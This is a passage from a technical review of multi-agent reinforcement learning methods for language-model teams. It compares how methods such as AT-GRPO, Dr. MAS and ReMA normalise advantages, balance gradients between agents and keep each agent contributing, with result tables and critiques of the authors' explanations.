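Both agents get the same advantage and act equally often, so their updates differ in size mainly because their replies differ in length. MAGRPO multiplies the advantage by the log-probability of the whole reply, which is a sum over tokens, so the agent that writes the long summary tends to get the larger gradient. *DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for large decentralised teams, trains with the mean log-probability per token instead. Liu and colleagues report results for the team's output but not how far each agent's policy moved.

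### Comparing replies to the same prompt

*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses diverging conversations with AT-GRPO, a method that groups replies only if they come from the same agent at the same turn of the same conversation. With ordinary sampling, every group after the first turn would contain a single reply. That reply's reward would equal the group mean, so its advantage would be zero, and an agent that acts only in later turns would learn nothing.

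AT-GRPO therefore branches at every step. The active agent writes four candidate replies to the same prompt, the algorithm scores them, and the conversation continues from the best one. The rewards combine a team score with a score for the agent's own task. Because the earlier messages are the same for all four candidates, comparing their scores resembles COMA's counterfactual baseline, with sampled replies in place of a critic.

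The table gives success rates in per cent for teams built from an 8-billion-parameter model. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Plan-Path is a route-finding task. CodeContests tests programming, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition.

| Task | Untrained team | GRPO | AT-GRPO, shared model | AT-GRPO, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
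| CodeContests | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

Plain GRPO made the team worse on CodeContests and AIME, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to groups that mix different prompts. This is plausible, but AT-GRPO changes the sampling as well as the grouping. Continuing from the best of four candidates gives later agents better prompts in training than they will get in use. Scoring each candidate immediately also does not measure whether a teammate could use it well later.

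Separate models weren't always better than a shared one. With 1.7 billion parameters, separate models scored 24.0 per cent on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with 20.9 for a shared model, but 35.2 on the mathematics benchmark OlympiadBench, compared with 39.6. On Plan-Path, swapping the two trained models' roles cut the success rate from 96 to 6 per cent, so the agents had specialised.

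In AT-GRPO, an agent can fall behind when its four candidates often earn the same reward, because a group with equal rewards has no effect on the agent's policy. Zhao and colleagues plot each role's reward during training. Both roles improve, but the curves don't show how many groups had no effect or how much each policy changed.

### An agent that runs mostly in failed attempts

Even when agents share one reward, an agent's average reward per call can differ greatly from the team's average per run. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, studied a team in which a verifier decides whether to call a search agent for more evidence or an answer agent to finish. Suppose four of five runs succeed, and the verifier calls the search agent once in one successful run and three times in the failed one. The search agent's average reward per call is 0.25, while the average over the five runs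 is 0.8.

Dr. MAS replaces the group's mean and standard deviation with $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$, computed only over agent k's own calls. In the example, the search agent's advantages become:

| Statistics used | Call in the successful run | Each call in the failed run | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole group's | +0.50 | −2.00 | 3.06 |
| The search agent's own | +1.73 | −0.58 | 1.00 |

Feng and colleagues show that, apart from a correlation term, the group's statistics multiply the mean square of the agent's gradient by

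$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

In a run with separate models of 7 billion parameters, the search agent's gradient norm rose above 80 under plain GRPO and then became undefined. The team of agents learned to stop calling the search agent.

The formula can't fully explain a spike of that size. Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient grows without limit if this factor does, but in a group of G runs the factor can't exceed G−1. No value in a group of five can be more than two standard deviations from the mean, so the normalisation multiplies each gradient by at most 2. The rest of the spike must have come from the policy's own gradients, perhaps because earlier oversized updates had made the policy unstable.

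The remedy nevertheless worked well in that run. The table gives the average accuracy over 16 attempts per question, in per cent.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group's | Group's | 28.0 |
| Agent's own | Group's | 39.1 |
| Group's | Agent's own | 42.9 |
| Agent's own | Agent's own | 43.8 |

In the other search settings, where GRPO didn't fail, the gains were only about 1 to 2.4 points. On mathematics they ranged from 2.2 to 4.5 points.

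These spikes are not the joint-clipping effect, since each agent clips its own ratio and Feng and colleagues' analysis leaves out the clip. Gradient spikes also appeared in the mathematics task, which used on-policy updates. If "on-policy" means one update per batch, the clip was inactive in that task.

A larger gradient doesn't necessarily mean that an agent learned more. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) found that differences in gradient size between tasks did not reflect differences in learning gains. KL divergence measures the change in an agent's policy more directly. Xie and colleagues use it in TeamTR, which updates one agent at a time and adjusts the step until the measured divergence per token is within that agent's limit. A per-token limit still allows longer replies to diverge more in total. With an average limit of 0.01 per token, a 50-token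 reply can diverge by 0.5 and a 1,000-token reply by 10.

### An agent that stops contributing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, examined ReMA, a method in which a meta-thinking agent plans and a reasoning agent carries out the plan. After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank message or repeated the plan. They measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to that agent's message and recording how much the predictions for the next message changed. During ReMA's training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the meta-thinking agent's influence grew.

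Zhang and colleagues argue that a factor of 1/T in ReMA's objective, where T is the number of turns in the conversation, favours short conversations in which one agent does little. If a two-turn and a six-turn conversation both succeed, each turn of the shorter one gets three times the weight.

But the same factor triples the penalty when a short conversation fails, although Zhang and colleagues state that short failures are penalised less. If short and long conversations succeed equally often, the rewards and penalties cancel on average for both. The factor then makes updates from short conversations noisier without favouring them. It makes the policy shift faster towards short conversations only when these already succeed more often, perhaps because questions that need many turns are harder.

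Removing the factor helped in practice. Dr. MAMR, which omits the factor, also rewards influential messages and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 58.4 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.0 for ReMA and 55.1 for a single agent trained with GRPO. Putting the factor back lowered the score on OlympiadBench from 52.3 to 47.9 per cent, and on AIME 2024 from 20.0 to 13.3, a difference of two questions out of 30.

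The study measured differences in the agents' influence, not in how far each agent could be updated. Both agents use the same model weights, so every update changes both. They also take the same number of turns in each conversation, so the factor of 1/T gives some conversations more weight than others but doesn't favor either agent. An agent can therefore stop contributing even when neither the clip nor the weighting limits it.
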